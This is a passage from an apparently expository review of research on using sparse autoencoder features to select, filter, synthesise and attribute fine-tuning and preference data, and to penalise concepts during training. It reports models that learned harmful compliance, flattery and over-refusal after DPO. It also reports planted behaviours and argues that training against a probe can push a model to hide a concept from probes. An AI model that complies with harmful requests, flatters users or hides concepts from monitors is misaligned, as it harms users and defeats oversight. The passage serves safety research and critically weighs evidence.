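Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*, applied the idea to instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on instructions and good responses. They trained an SAE with 131,072 features on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and counted a feature as active if its strength was above 10. Their two algorithms go through the candidates from the longest instruction to the shortest, collecting features as they select examples. GreedSelect selects an example if it activates at least one feature not yet collected. SimScale selects an example if it activates less than 80% of the features collected so far. If either algorithm reaches the end of the list before selecting enough examples, it empties its collection of features and starts again on the remaining examples.

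They fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on 1,000, 3,000 or 5,000 examples from two public datasets, Alpaca and WizardLM. Their baselines took the longest instructions, the longest responses, examples with new topic tags (#InsTag), or examples whose embeddings differed from those already chosen (Repr Filter). The scores below are percentages of instructions followed on IFEval, a test whose instructions a program can check, under the more lenient of its two ways of checking:

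| Method | Alpaca 1k | Alpaca 3k | Alpaca 5k | WizardLM 1k | WizardLM 3k | WizardLM 5k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #InsTag | 30.3 | 35.3 | – | 41.1 | 46.2 | 47.4 |
| Longest instruction | 35.4 | 43.3 | 42.0 | 38.6 | 45.1 | 47.7 |
| Longest response | 34.5 | 37.1 | 36.8 | 40.3 | 43.5 | 45.0 |
| Repr Filter | 33.0 | 36.5 | 37.9 | 38.3 | 44.5 | 46.4 |
| GreedSelect | 44.9 | 43.7 | 39.0 | 40.1 | 51.0 | 48.2 |
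| SimScale | 37.4 | 42.9 | 43.7 | 41.3 | 44.2 | 48.4 |

Training on all the data gave scores of 48.7 for Alpaca and 52.0 for WizardLM. GreedSelect used 3,000 of WizardLM's 70,000 examples and came within about a point of the full set's score.

In each of the six columns, one of the two SAE methods scores highest, but the lead is under two points in four of them, and picking the better method after seeing the results biases the comparison in the SAE's favor. Neither method beats "longest instruction" in all six. The largest lead is also doubtful. For GreedSelect with 1,000 Alpaca examples, Yang and colleagues report 44.9 in this comparison and 37.5 in another that appears to use the same settings. The lower figure would cut the lead from 9.5 points to about 2. The comparison also lacks a randomly chosen training set, so we can't tell how much any of the methods improved on random selection.

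The SAE may contribute little to SimScale's results. SimScale's selection rule gets easier to satisfy as the collection grows. Once the collection holds twice as many features as any single text activates, no text can reach the 80% threshold for rejection, so every remaining text passes. If the researchers ran the algorithm as published, it would then select the longest remaining instructions. Its scores are indeed close to those of the longest-instruction baseline, ranging from 0.8 points below to 2.7 above.

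Stronger evidence for GreedSelect comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model compares two models' answers. After correcting for answer length, a model trained on 5,000 WizardLM examples chosen by GreedSelect won 22.8% of comparisons against the benchmark's reference model. The best of the three baselines tested won 9.6%, but "longest instruction" was not among them.

### Selecting for a target task

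Ma, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Specific Data Selection for Instruction Tuning via Monosemantic Neuronal Activations*, looked for examples that resemble a target task. ("Monosemantic" describes a unit that responds to one concept.) They used an SAE for Llama-3-8B and mean pooling, then averaged the results for 9 to 285 examples of the task into a prototype t. They scored each candidate x by its generalised Jaccard similarity to the prototype:

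Σ min(xₖ, tₖ) / Σ max(xₖ, tₖ)

For x = (0.4, 0.2, 0) and t = (0.3, 0.3, 0.1), the smaller entries at each position add up to 0.5 and the larger ones to 0.8, so the similarity is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. Identical vectors score 1, and vectors with no active feature in common score 0.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the top-scoring 5% of OpenHermes-2.5, a collection of about a million examples. The model averaged 55.8 on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and programming, compared with 52.7 after training on a random 5% and 54.2 after training on the whole collection. With a second collection of 270,000 examples, training on the selected 5% and training on the whole collection both gave a score of 67.2, compared with 66.1 for a random 5%.

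Much of the first gain came from matching the data to the task, which simpler tools can also do. A method that compares short sequences of words reached 54.7. Across two models and the two collections, the SAE method beat its best competitor by 0.4 to 1.8 points. Ma and colleagues tried to isolate the SAE's contribution by using raw activations from the same layer instead, and the score on the second collection fell from 67.2 to 65.2. But the raw-activation scores are identical on every test to those of a baseline that used cosine similarity, so the comparison seems to have changed the similarity measure as well as removing the SAE.

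Researchers have not settled which representation is best for this purpose. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) found that distance to the target, measured with gradient-based representations, strongly predicted performance. In tests by Ma and colleagues, however, a gradient-based method reached 54.7 on the first collection but did worse than random selection on the second.

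### A toxicity filter made of features

A developer can also use features to remove texts. In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team built a toxicity classifier from SAE features without further training. For each of 13 languages, they took 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts and ranked every feature by the share of toxic texts on which it was active minus the share of clean ones. They kept at most ten features from a layer and classified a new text as toxic if any of them was active on any token.

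On 1,000 other English texts, the best layer reached an F1 above 0.90. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a classifier with both at 0.90 would miss a tenth of the toxic texts. Choosing the layer by its test score slightly inflates the result, but a layer chosen using only the first set of texts did nearly as well. Training on a tenth of the labelled texts gave about 99% of the full performance. Given the results of Kantamneni and colleagues, a plain probe would probably detect toxicity at least as well, but the feature rule lets a developer trace each decision to a feature and a token.

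When the Qwen Team applied the English features to other languages, the features worked well in Russian and French, less well in Arabic and Chinese, and especially poorly in Amharic. A developer who used them to filter a multilingual dataset would remove most of the toxic English text but leave much of the toxic Amharic text.

### Writing examples for missing features

Filtering and selection only work with existing texts, but the Qwen Team also generated new safety data for Qwen3-8B. A language model scored each feature's relevance to safety training from its label, and the team targeted the features that scored above a cut-off. The team then ran Qwen3-8B on a sample of WildJailbreak, a public set of harmful and harmless prompts, both direct and disguised, and listed the target features that none of the sampled prompts activated.

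For each missing target feature, a language model wrote a direct request based on the feature's label and then rewrote it in disguised forms. A model also wrote the responses, refusing harmful requests and answering the others helpfully. The team kept only the examples whose prompts activated the target feature.

The finished data activated 99.74% of the target features, while the same number of randomly generated safety examples left a substantial part uncovered. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the last step discards every example that misses its target. Coverage then falls short of 100% only where the generator never produced a suitable prompt. A better test is how the model behaves after training. All the models below also trained on 50,000 general examples:

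| Safety examples added | Harmful requests that succeed (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 3.5 | 61.75 |
| 8,000 real | 22.0 | 34.5 | 71.75 |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 random synthetic | 20.0 | 36.0 | 72.00 |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 feature-driven | 24.0 | 20.5 | 77.75 |
| 120,000 real | 21.0 | 21.5 | 78.75 |

The model trained on 8,000 safety examples, half of them feature-driven, came within a point of the accuracy reached with 120,000 real examples. Its scores on general tests such as mathematics and factual knowledge were level with or slightly higher than those from training on the random synthetic data.

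The accuracy column is 100 minus the average of two error rates, unnecessary refusals and successful attacks. Compared with random synthetic data, feature-driven data cut unnecessary refusals by 15.5 points, which added 7.75 points to accuracy, and raised successful attacks by 4 points, which subtracted 2. The net gain of 5.75 points therefore came entirely from fewer unnecessary refusals. Whether this is better safety, as the Qwen Team describe it, depends on how much worse a successful attack is than an unnecessary refusal. If a successful attack is more than about four times as bad (15.5 / 4 = 3.9), the random data was the better choice.

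All the error rates are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests that the team tested 200 prompts of each kind. If so, the rise in successful attacks amounts to eight prompts and could easily be chance, but the fall in refusals is probably too large to be chance. At most, one can conclude that feature-driven data taught the model to recognize harmless requests better and did not make it more resistant to harmful ones.

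### Coverage of features and coverage of behaviour

Coverage of 99.74% doesn't mean that the data deals with nearly every kind of harm, though a developer may read it that way. A feature counts as covered if a single prompt activates it, however weakly, and the calculation doesn't include the responses. If someone replaced every refusal in the dataset with a harmful answer, coverage would be the same, but training would teach the opposite behaviour. A harm for which the SAE has no feature can't lower the score either. The Qwen Team calls coverage a proxy that doesn't guarantee better behaviour.

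Feature coverage can be a good proxy for a trained model's accuracy, though. In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) introduced the synthesis method that the Qwen Team drew on. They took target features from a large reference dataset and generated examples for those missing from a smaller one. In toxicity detection, coverage correlated at 0.95 with the trained model's accuracy across the datasets they compared. Better methods could produce this correlation by increasing coverage and also improving the text. But Li and colleagues also varied coverage directly, writing examples for 30%, 60%, 90% or all of the missing features. Accuracy rose at each step, even when they held the total at 200 examples.

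That experiment is the best evidence that covering more features can improve behaviour, but the concepts relevant to its task, such as theft or cheating in an exam, are mostly visible in the text. Li and colleagues caution that features from a single layer may not be enough for complex reasoning, and cite weaker early results in mathematics and programming. Measurements of the link between coverage and behaviour are therefore mixed. The relationship was close in toxicity detection, but *Qwen-Scope* reports no improvement against harmful requests. The danger that a well-covered dataset leaves out an unknown harm is an inference from the definition of coverage.

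### When the feature or its label is wrong

Choosing relevant features is error-prone. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) describes a method that looks for features active more often on safety data than on general data, but it also picked up irrelevant features for health statistics and academic roles. It picked up the academic feature because academic role-play appears often in safety datasets and rarely in ordinary instructions. Even so, the 1,200 examples the method chose covered 91.7% of the features that a language model had labelled as safety-related, compared with 70.8% for a random set of the same size. The irrelevant features took up part of the selection, but they evidently didn't stop the method from covering most of the relevant ones.

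Synthesis depends even more on labels, because the generator writes from them. For example, the feature for places in Italy had the automatic label "names of researchers and scientific authors". A generator given that label would write requests about researchers. The final check would keep only the few that mention Italian researchers, since those activate the feature. The resulting dataset would pass the check but would be small and cover only Italian scientists. If the developer had also told the generator to write refusals, training might make the model more likely to refuse requests on that subject.

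Researchers have measured only the early part of this chain. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) asked a language model to write new passages like those that activated a feature. In preliminary trials, adding the feature's automatic label to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the feature. From reading samples, they attributed this to labels that were too general or imprecise. Li and colleagues avoid some of this problem by showing the generator one example that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly, which raised coverage. They also corrupted some labels to test robustness, and concluded that language models label features reliably enough for the method. The claim that a consistently wrong label would change the trained model's behaviour in the way just described is an inference.

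### Length and other surface traits

Longer texts have more chances to activate a feature. If a feature had a 1% chance of being active on each token, independently of the other tokens, it would be active somewhere in 18% of 20-token texts and 87% of 200-token texts. Yang and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.92 between a text's length and its number of active features. They took this to explain why training on the longest responses works well. It also means that a method that rewards new features will tend to prefer long texts, whatever they contain.

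Ma and colleagues measured the effects of such a bias. When they summed feature strengths over tokens instead of averaging them, the method favoured texts about as long as the target examples. In the numerical example above, repeating the text would double its summed strengths to (0.8, 0.4, 0) and lower its similarity from 0.63 to 0.46, though its content is the same. For a test of general knowledge, the target examples had an average length of 151, while the selected examples had an average length of 153 with summing and 499 with averaging. Averaging improved the scores on all five tests, by 0.9 to 4.5 points.

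Averaging removes the direct effect of length, but the selected texts were still longer than random ones for four of the five tasks, possibly because longer texts were more relevant. To find out, a developer could compare the selection with random texts of the same lengths. The same check works for other surface traits, such as punctuation, formatting or an academic tone. So far, the effects of these traits on feature-based selection have mostly been inferred.

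### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose a developer has 10,000 texts, of which 500 are harmful, and discards every text on which a harm feature is active. The feature is active on 400 of the harmful texts and, for simplicity, on none of the harmless ones. That leaves 9,600 texts, 100 of them harmful, so filtering has reduced the harmful share from 5% to about 1%.

Suppose a developer filters training data with a feature and removes 400 of 500 harmful texts. An auditor who checks the remaining data with the same feature will find no harmful texts, because the developer has already removed every text that the feature could flag. The auditor would also find none if the filter had caught only 50 of the 500, or none at all, so the result gives no evidence of how many harmful texts remain. No experiment is needed to establish this, and it holds for any detector, including a plain probe or a list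 of banned words.

Tian and colleagues measured how often features miss relevant texts. They tested features of a million-feature SAE for Gemma-2-2B on ten newly written passages each. Most features were active on most of their passages, but of 1,347 features with highly rated labels, 82 were active on half or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human readers judged 79% of a sample of the missed passages indistinguishable from passages that activate the feature, close to the 83% for passages that did activate it. The researchers excluded rare features and those that failed on shortened versions of their own examples, so the results may underestimate how often a feature for a rare kind of harm would miss relevant texts.

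Average sensitivity was lower in SAEs with larger dictionaries. One known reason a feature fails to activate on relevant text is feature absorption, in which a more specific feature activates in its place. For example, a mathematics feature may be inactive on a passage about algebra because an algebra feature is active there. Similarly, a general feature for harmful requests might be inactive on requests that have their own, more specific feature.

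The missed texts are therefore unlikely to be a random fifth of the harmful ones. If the feature came from English data, as in the Qwen Team's transfer test, most of the 100 missed texts might be in Amharic. A model trained on the remaining data could then learn to avoid harm in English but not in Amharic, and an audit with the same feature would probably miss the harmful Amharic outputs. This effect on the trained model is inferred from the measured differences in detection across languages.

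A developer who knows the feature's recall can estimate how many texts it missed. If the recall is 80% and the feature caught 400 texts, there were about 500 in total and it missed about 100. The recall has to be measured on labelled texts like those in the dataset, since recall measured on English texts would be misleading for a multilingual dataset. A second detector also helps to the extent that it misses different texts. A feature from another SAE might work, since Ghosh and colleagues found that some SAEs have few features in common, but it could still miss the same texts.

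The most dependable check is to have people read a random sample of what the filter kept. If they read 300 of the 9,600 texts, they would expect to find about three harmful ones and would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

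## Tracing learned behaviour to training examples

A filter only removes what its developer has thought to look for. DPO can teach a model unintended differences between the chosen and rejected answers, and developers can use features to list those differences before training. They can also trace a behaviour that has already appeared back to the preference pairs that taught it.

### Predicting what preference data will teach

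Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to predict the effects of training on Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs from Ai2. They took a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not DPO, ran both answers of every pair through it, and recorded the SAE features. Because an SAE often splits one concept into many narrow features, they grouped features that tend to be active on the same texts into 814 clusters.

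Each pair then gets a score between −1 and 1 for each cluster. A feature counts as present in an answer if it is active on more than 1% of the answer's tokens. The score is the number of the cluster's features present in the chosen answer, minus the number present in the rejected answer, divided by the cluster's size. For example, if a cluster has five features for refusal phrases, and the chosen answer has none of them while the rejected answer has four, the score is (0 − 4)/5 = −0.8.

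The researchers also sorted the pairs into 512 groups with similar content, using the features active in either answer. This grouping ignores which answer was chosen, so the groups don't depend on the preferences being measured. For each group and cluster, they compared the average score inside the group with the average outside it. If the refusal cluster averages −0.30 among pairs about illegal activities and −0.02 elsewhere, the difference is −0.28, so they would predict that DPO will make the model refuse such requests less often. Subtracting the outside average removes differences common to the whole dataset, such as the tendency of longer chosen answers to activate more features of every kind. To guard against flukes, they kept only differences with the same sign in both halves of the data.

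Another version of the method selects the pairs whose prompts most strongly activate a cluster of features, then compares the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs. This can distinguish refusals of dangerous requests from refusals of harmless requests for advice, whereas a dataset-wide average might show only that refusals are common among chosen answers.

### What R² = 0.9 measures

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on Dolci with DPO and had it answer prompts from the dataset before and after training. They ran the SAE over these answers and compared the change in each cluster with the predicted change. A straight line fitted to the predicted changes accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes (an R² of 0.9) for the dataset-wide predictions, and 58% for the prompt-specific ones. The researchers attribute the lower figure to the rarity of many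 prompt clusters, which each make up only about 0.1% of the data.

R² compares predictions and outcomes measured with the same SAE, so it leaves out any behaviour for which the SAE has no feature. An R² of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean that the method predicts 90% of the behaviours a model will learn. A wrong cluster label wouldn't affect R², but a developer relying on the label would expect the wrong change. Some agreement between prediction and outcome is also unsurprising, because DPO raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones and the test used prompts from the same dataset.

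Goodfire's announcement of the work, *Predictive Data Debugging*, argues that a language model reading the dataset would have to guess what training will teach, whereas a developer can measure it using features. This may be right, but Bhalla and colleagues don't report how well a language model would have done on the same task.

More convincing evidence comes from behaviours that the researchers measured without the SAE. The dataset-wide version had flagged pairs that favour compliance with unsafe requests, and standard safety tests confirmed that DPO made the model less safe. The prompt-specific version flagged much stranger behaviours, including praise for users who ask nonsensical physics questions and a genre of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Both increased after training. General tests of sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with the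 user, barely changed, so a developer who relied on them would have missed the physics problem. However, the researchers selected these successes from their most interesting findings and don't report how many highly ranked predictions failed.

### Describing preferences without the model's activations

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) applied an SAE to preference data without using the activations of the model being trained. They used a separate model to produce embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a text, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's in each pair. For each of seven datasets, they trained a small SAE on these differences, with 32 features, about four of which are active for a given pair. A language model labelled the features, and they kept a label only if it predicted the feature's values on new pairs.

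To find out which features people reward, they fitted

P(first answer preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ),

where z is the feature's value for the pair and ℓ is the difference in length. Including ℓ keeps a general taste for long answers from passing as a taste for whatever long answers contain. On LMArena, where members of the public vote between two models' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, an older dataset of human preferences, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14. A developer who mixes the two datasets may therefore be giving the model contradictory lessons about refusal.

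The features predicted people's choices with an average AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a reward model trained to predict them. In one dataset, some annotators had explained their choices, and 60% of these explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. Movva and colleagues also used the anti-refusal feature to find harmful LMArena examples and corrected their labels. This improved safety by 37% on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, without reducing overall performance.

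These features come from the text alone, so they describe what a dataset rewards but not how a particular model represents it. Two models could learn different behaviour from the same pairs. The method also doesn't suit questions with a right answer, such as those in mathematics. The researchers removed these because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness.

### Cancelling an unwanted lesson

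Once developers have found an unwanted lesson in the data, they can try to stop the model from learning it. Bhalla and colleagues start from the objective described earlier, average reward minus β times the KL divergence. The model that maximises it gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β).

If the total reward r is a sum of contributions from separate concepts, each concept multiplies the answer's probability by its own factor. Suppose β = 1 and mentioning goblins adds 0.7 to the reward. Answers that mention goblins then become about twice as likely relative to otherwise equal answers, since e^0.7 is about 2. Subtracting the 0.7 removes that factor and leaves the others unchanged, provided the concepts are independent.

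Developers can subtract a concept's contribution in several ways. They can delete the pairs or tokens that express the concept, or steer the model towards it during training. They can add an instruction to the prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, a technique called inoculation prompting, so that the model has less reason to adopt the trait when the instruction is absent. Or they can change the DPO loss to

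−log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) + λ[s(chosen) − s(rejected)] ),

where r(chosen) and r(rejected) are the log-ratios from the original DPO loss and s is the concept's score. Bhalla and colleagues call this reward shaping. In their safety experiments, they computed every score beforehand on a frozen copy, so no gradient passed through the tool.

At the start of ordinary DPO, a pair's gradient has a weight of 0.5. If the chosen answer scores 1 higher on the concept than the rejected one, shaping with λ = 2 lowers the weight to 1 − σ(2), or 0.12, because the concept already accounts for most of the preference. With λ = −2, the weight rises to 0.88. Shaping can therefore increase a pair's influence on training as well as reduce it, whereas deleting the pair can only remove that influence.

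Real concepts are often not independent. When the researchers targeted one formatting habit, such as bold text, the model usually also changed its use of emojis, tables and dashes. A plain probe for a single habit tended to detect formatting in general. SAE features had fewer side effects but also reduced the targeted habit less, possibly because each feature covered only some instances of the habit.

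### The planted goblins

Bhalla and colleagues first tried the repairs on behaviour they had deliberately trained into a model. They rewrote about 5% of the fine-tuning answers to mention goblins and replaced about 5% of the preference pairs with new ones where the chosen answer mentioned goblins and the rejected answer did not. The trained model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated test questions. Deleting tokens, shaping, steering and inoculation prompting all greatly reduced these mentions.

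The paper supports Goodfire's claim that the method can fix a known fault, but not its claim that the method can find one. The researchers built their goblin direction from a separate set of answers with and without goblins, so they already knew what they were looking for. They don't report whether someone who didn't know about the goblins could have found them from the ranked list of predictions. A single conspicuous word is also easy to detect, and their direction identified it with an AUROC of 1.00.

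Results for planted behaviours can depend on how researchers plant them. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) describes models given the same behaviour using training data generated in two different ways. The behaviour was consistently harder to read from the models trained on the regenerated data, though how much harder varied widely.

### The safety regression

The loss of safety after DPO is a better test, because nobody planted it. For each of four models, Bhalla and colleagues computed a refusal direction and used it to score the answers in every pair. They then either deleted the 5% of pairs in which the rejected answer looked most like a refusal relative to the chosen one, or shaped the loss to favour refusal. The 70-billion-parameter model used a different preference dataset, Tulu 3. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of harmful responses and the second is the percentage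 of harmless requests that the model answered:

| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | DPO without the 5% | DPO with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 / 88.8 | 21.7 / 98.8 | 15.6 / 96.0 | 4.0 / 84.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0 / 89.6 | 13.2 / 98.0 | 5.8 / 93.2 | 1.4 / 80.4 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0 / 90.0 | 14.3 / 100.0 | 5.1 / 97.6 | 3.4 / 96.4 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4 / 88.4 | 19.7 / 97.6 | 5.0 / 94.0 | 0.3 / 85.6 |

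Deleting the pairs reduced harmful responses to their pre-DPO level or lower in all four models, and each model still answered more harmless requests than it had before DPO. Shaping reduced harmful responses further, but three of the four models then refused more harmless requests than they had before DPO. With either repair, the models scored within about a point of those trained with ordinary DPO on tests of general ability. For the two smaller models, the researchers report the best of several settings, which makes the results look somewhat better than they are. They tried only one setting of each repair on the two larger models.

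This fixes a fault in widely used data. As with the Qwen Team's synthetic safety data, whether shaping is better than deletion depends on how a developer weighs harmful answers against unnecessary refusals.

### Faults that the repairs did not remove

The same approach mostly failed on the narrow behaviours that the prompt-specific version had flagged. The researchers measured each on 100 prompts:

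| Behaviour | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Best repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented web links (number) | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Praise for nonsensical physics questions (scale of 1 to 7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |
| Crude fan fiction (average score) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |
| Naming a benchmark from its description (%) | 8 | 25 | 23 |

Only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant, and it undid just 15% of the increase. This reduction came from the best repair, which used a plain text search rather than interpretability to delete 9,732 pairs whose chosen answers contained links. Shaping with a learned direction left 399 invented links at best, and its weakest setting produced slightly more than ordinary DPO. For physics, shaping undid about 44% of the increase in praise, but with so few prompts this could be chance.

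Deleting the cluster of pairs that the method had flagged for fan fiction left the score slightly higher, at 3.91. Deleting the flagged benchmark cluster also failed, with 28% of benchmarks named. Bhalla and colleagues found a much larger set of similar stories in the supervised fine-tuning data, which the model had learned from before DPO. They suggest that other preference pairs then strengthened the habit indirectly, for example by teaching the model to write fan fiction in general. If so, the flagged cluster correctly indicated what the model would learn but did not fully explain why.

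### Starting from a behaviour

Developers can also start with a direction for a behaviour and look for training examples whose activations point the same way. Chen, Arditi and colleagues did this in 2025 with persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as flattery. Bhalla and colleagues, who reused the method, describe how a model answers the same questions under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to show its opposite. A judge discards the answers that don't match their instructions, and the vector is the difference between the average activations of the two sets.

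Developers can screen fine-tuning data by comparing each training answer with the answer the model would have given by itself. If the training answer scores 3.0 on the flattery vector and the model's own answer scores 1.2, the example should push the model towards flattery. If both score 3.0, the example teaches the model little that is new, however flattering it is. Developers can run this screen before training, but only for traits they have thought to name.

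Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, extends the idea to DPO and to behaviour discovered after training. It studies OLMo 2 7B, an earlier Ai2 model. After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests only if the user added an instruction about format, such as a word limit. Before DPO, it refused these requests with or without the instruction.

The researchers collected 150 prompts that produced this change. For each, they ran the old and new answers through the pre-DPO model, averaged the activations over tokens, and subtracted the old answer's average from the new one's. The mean of these differences is their probe. They computed a similar difference, chosen minus rejected, for each of the 378,000 preference pairs, and ranked the pairs by cosine similarity with the probe. For example, if the probe were (3, 4) and a pair's difference were (4,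 3), the similarity would be 24/25, or 0.96. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers would change it to −0.96.

In the real data, similarities ranged from about 0.59 to −0.63. In the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen answer complied with an offensive request and the rejected answer refused it. The researchers edited the data, trained again from the same starting point, and measured harmful compliance on 120 separate prompts from real users:

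- Removing the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, cut harmful compliance by 63%.
- Swapping the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs cut it by 78%, with a small loss in mathematics.
- Removing every pair with an answer from any of four source models, out of the 20 that had written the data, cut it by 84%.

They compared the probe with random removal, with a language model that rated the toxicity of both answers, and with a gradient-based ranking. The probe did better than the other methods when they removed 30,000 pairs, but the language model and the gradient method did better than the probe when they removed the smallest number they tried. Filtering didn't noticeably affect mathematics or instruction-following. Both filtering and swapping slightly increased refusals of harmless requests.

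Ranking the dataset cost about $30 in computing time with the probe, $320 with the gradient method and $500 with the language model. These figures exclude the cost of building the probe. To find the 150 prompts, the researchers generated 8,000 requests and sampled 100 answers to each from both models, with and without formatting instructions. A language model then graded all 3.2 million answers, about four times as many as the language-model ranking needed. The probe is therefore cheap for a developer who already has suitable examples or wants to search many datasets for the same behaviour, but probably not for one running a single search from scratch.

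### Evidence from outside Goodfire

The Dolci and OLMo 2 studies both come from Goodfire, which is building the Dolci techniques into Silico, its commercial platform for model design. The company's announcement of its results includes an invitation for customers to sign up. Goodfire therefore has an interest in which cases it presents and how it describes them, as the difference between its two accounts of the goblin test suggests. This doesn't make the results wrong, and the papers report several failures.

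Ai2 (2026) endorsed the findings in its own account of the Dolci work, even though it made the data and so had some reason to object. However, it reports no test of its own. Its release of the preference pairs, intermediate models and training recipes is more useful, because it lets others repeat the experiments.

Movva and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley and Meta, provide the best outside support. Using a different kind of SAE and different data, they also found that preference labels can reward harmful compliance and that correcting those labels improves safety. Their work supports the general approach but doesn't replicate the R² of 0.9 or the 63% reduction.

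### What removal and retraining prove

An attribution to training data is faithful if the identified examples contributed to the behaviour. The most direct test is to remove those examples and train again. OLMo 2 complied much less often when trained without the 30,000 identified pairs, while removing pairs at random did not have the same effect. As a group, those pairs therefore helped to cause the behaviour in that training run.

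The result doesn't show that each of the 30,000 pairs contributed to harmful compliance, or that the ranking correctly identified why they did. Removing the pairs ranked highest by the language model or the gradient method, which used other criteria, also reduced harmful compliance. When the researchers used several methods to identify the four worst source models, each method produced a different set. The 84% reduction is also less precise than it sounds, because removing four models would delete more than a third of the dataset if the pairs drew evenly on all 20.

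Swapping labels had a larger effect than filtering, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. A swapped pair teaches the model to refuse a harmful request, which would probably reduce harmful compliance even if the original pair had never contributed to it. Shaping strong enough to amplify refusal has the same limitation. Either method may be a good repair, but only removing the original examples tests whether they were responsible.

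The result is also ambiguous when removing examples doesn't change the behaviour. If two groups of examples can each teach the behaviour on their own, removing only one leaves the behaviour in place, as with the two interchangeable features described earlier. The flagged fan-fiction pairs may therefore have taught the model something even though deleting them didn't help.

A ranking will also always put some pairs at the top, even if the dataset mostly teaches the opposite behaviour. Finding the pairs that most favour compliance therefore doesn't explain why they outweighed the pairs that favour refusal. When Goodfire clustered pairs by the behaviours they resembled, some pairs related to harmful requests taught compliance and others taught refusal. The model still became more compliant, which the similarity scores don't explain.

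Finally, retraining only shows changes in the behaviours that someone measures. Xiao and Aranguri checked mathematics, instruction-following and unnecessary refusals, but many of their highest-ranked pairs contained requests for crude comedy, including one for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. A model trained without such pairs might become worse at satire or more reluctant to write it, and none of the three tests would reveal this.

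## Adding features to the loss or altering activations during fine-tuning

Developers can also use features within the training step, by adding a feature's measured value to the loss or by changing the model's activations. Both methods can meet their own measure of success and still leave the unwanted concept in the model.

### Penalising a probe's score

The simplest version adds a probe's score to the ordinary loss:

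L = L_task + λp, where p = σ(w·h + b).

L_task measures how poorly the model fits its training examples, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative of σ is σ(1 − σ), and the derivative of w·h + b with respect to h is w, so the chain rule gives

∂L/∂h = ∂L_task/∂h + λp(1 − p)w.

For a single weight θ in the model, the penalty adds λp(1 − p) times w·(∂h/∂θ) to the gradient. The penalty therefore affects a weight only if changing that weight moves the activation along w. Weights in the layers after the probe don't affect h, so only the task loss trains them. The factor p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and falls to about 0.01 when p is 0.99 or 0.01, so the penalty adds little to the gradient on examples the probe scores close to 0 or 1.

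Suppose a model insults the user whenever the two numbers in an activation add up to at least 1, and on some prompt both are 1. The developer's probe uses only the first number, with w = (4, 0) and b = −2. Its score is σ(2), or 0.88, and the penalty's gradient is λ × (0.42, 0). Training lowers the first number to 0, which reduces the score to 0.12. But the second number is still 1, so the model still insults the user, and a new probe fitted to the second number would detect this.

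A larger λ may not help. Suppose the training answers contain insults, so the task loss is (h₁ + h₂ − 2)². This is zero at both (1, 1) and (0, 2), but the probe's score is much lower at (0, 2). However heavily the developer weights the penalty, the optimiser can lower it without raising the task loss by moving the concept from the first number to the second. If the training answers were polite, the task loss would push both numbers down, and the penalty would only speed this up.

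In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, advises against repeatedly fitting a new probe to the second number and continuing to train. He expects that after training against one frozen probe, a developer could probably fit another that works. Refitting the probe every hundred steps would make the penalty more effective, but it would also put pressure on the model to represent the concept in a form that no simple probe can read. A commenter objected that the model would probably just move the concept to another direction each time, where a new probe could find it. Nanda replied that repeated refitting applies much more optimisation to whether a probe can read the concept, though he presents this as a guess that needs testing.

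### Removing a concept from the gradient

Instead of adding a penalty, a developer might try to delete the unwanted part of each update. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* uses the example of training text in which someone does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Gradient attribution shows which SAE features the text would strengthen. They include arithmetic and pirate speech, but also encouraging language and phrases that begin with "So". If d is the pirate feature's direction, scaled to length 1, and g is the gradient at that layer, the developer can replace g with

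g′ = g − (g·d)d.

For g = (3, 4) and d = (1, 0), this gives g′ = (0, 4), so the update no longer pushes along d.

The projected gradient can still teach the model to talk like a pirate. If the direction (0.6, 0.8) also contributes to pirate speech, the original gradient has a component of 5 along it and the projected gradient still has 3.2. Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, said in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, that projection works very poorly because components that support pirate speech exist throughout the model. If the developer blocks the gradient halfway through the model, the model still learns pirate speech through a component in a later layer.

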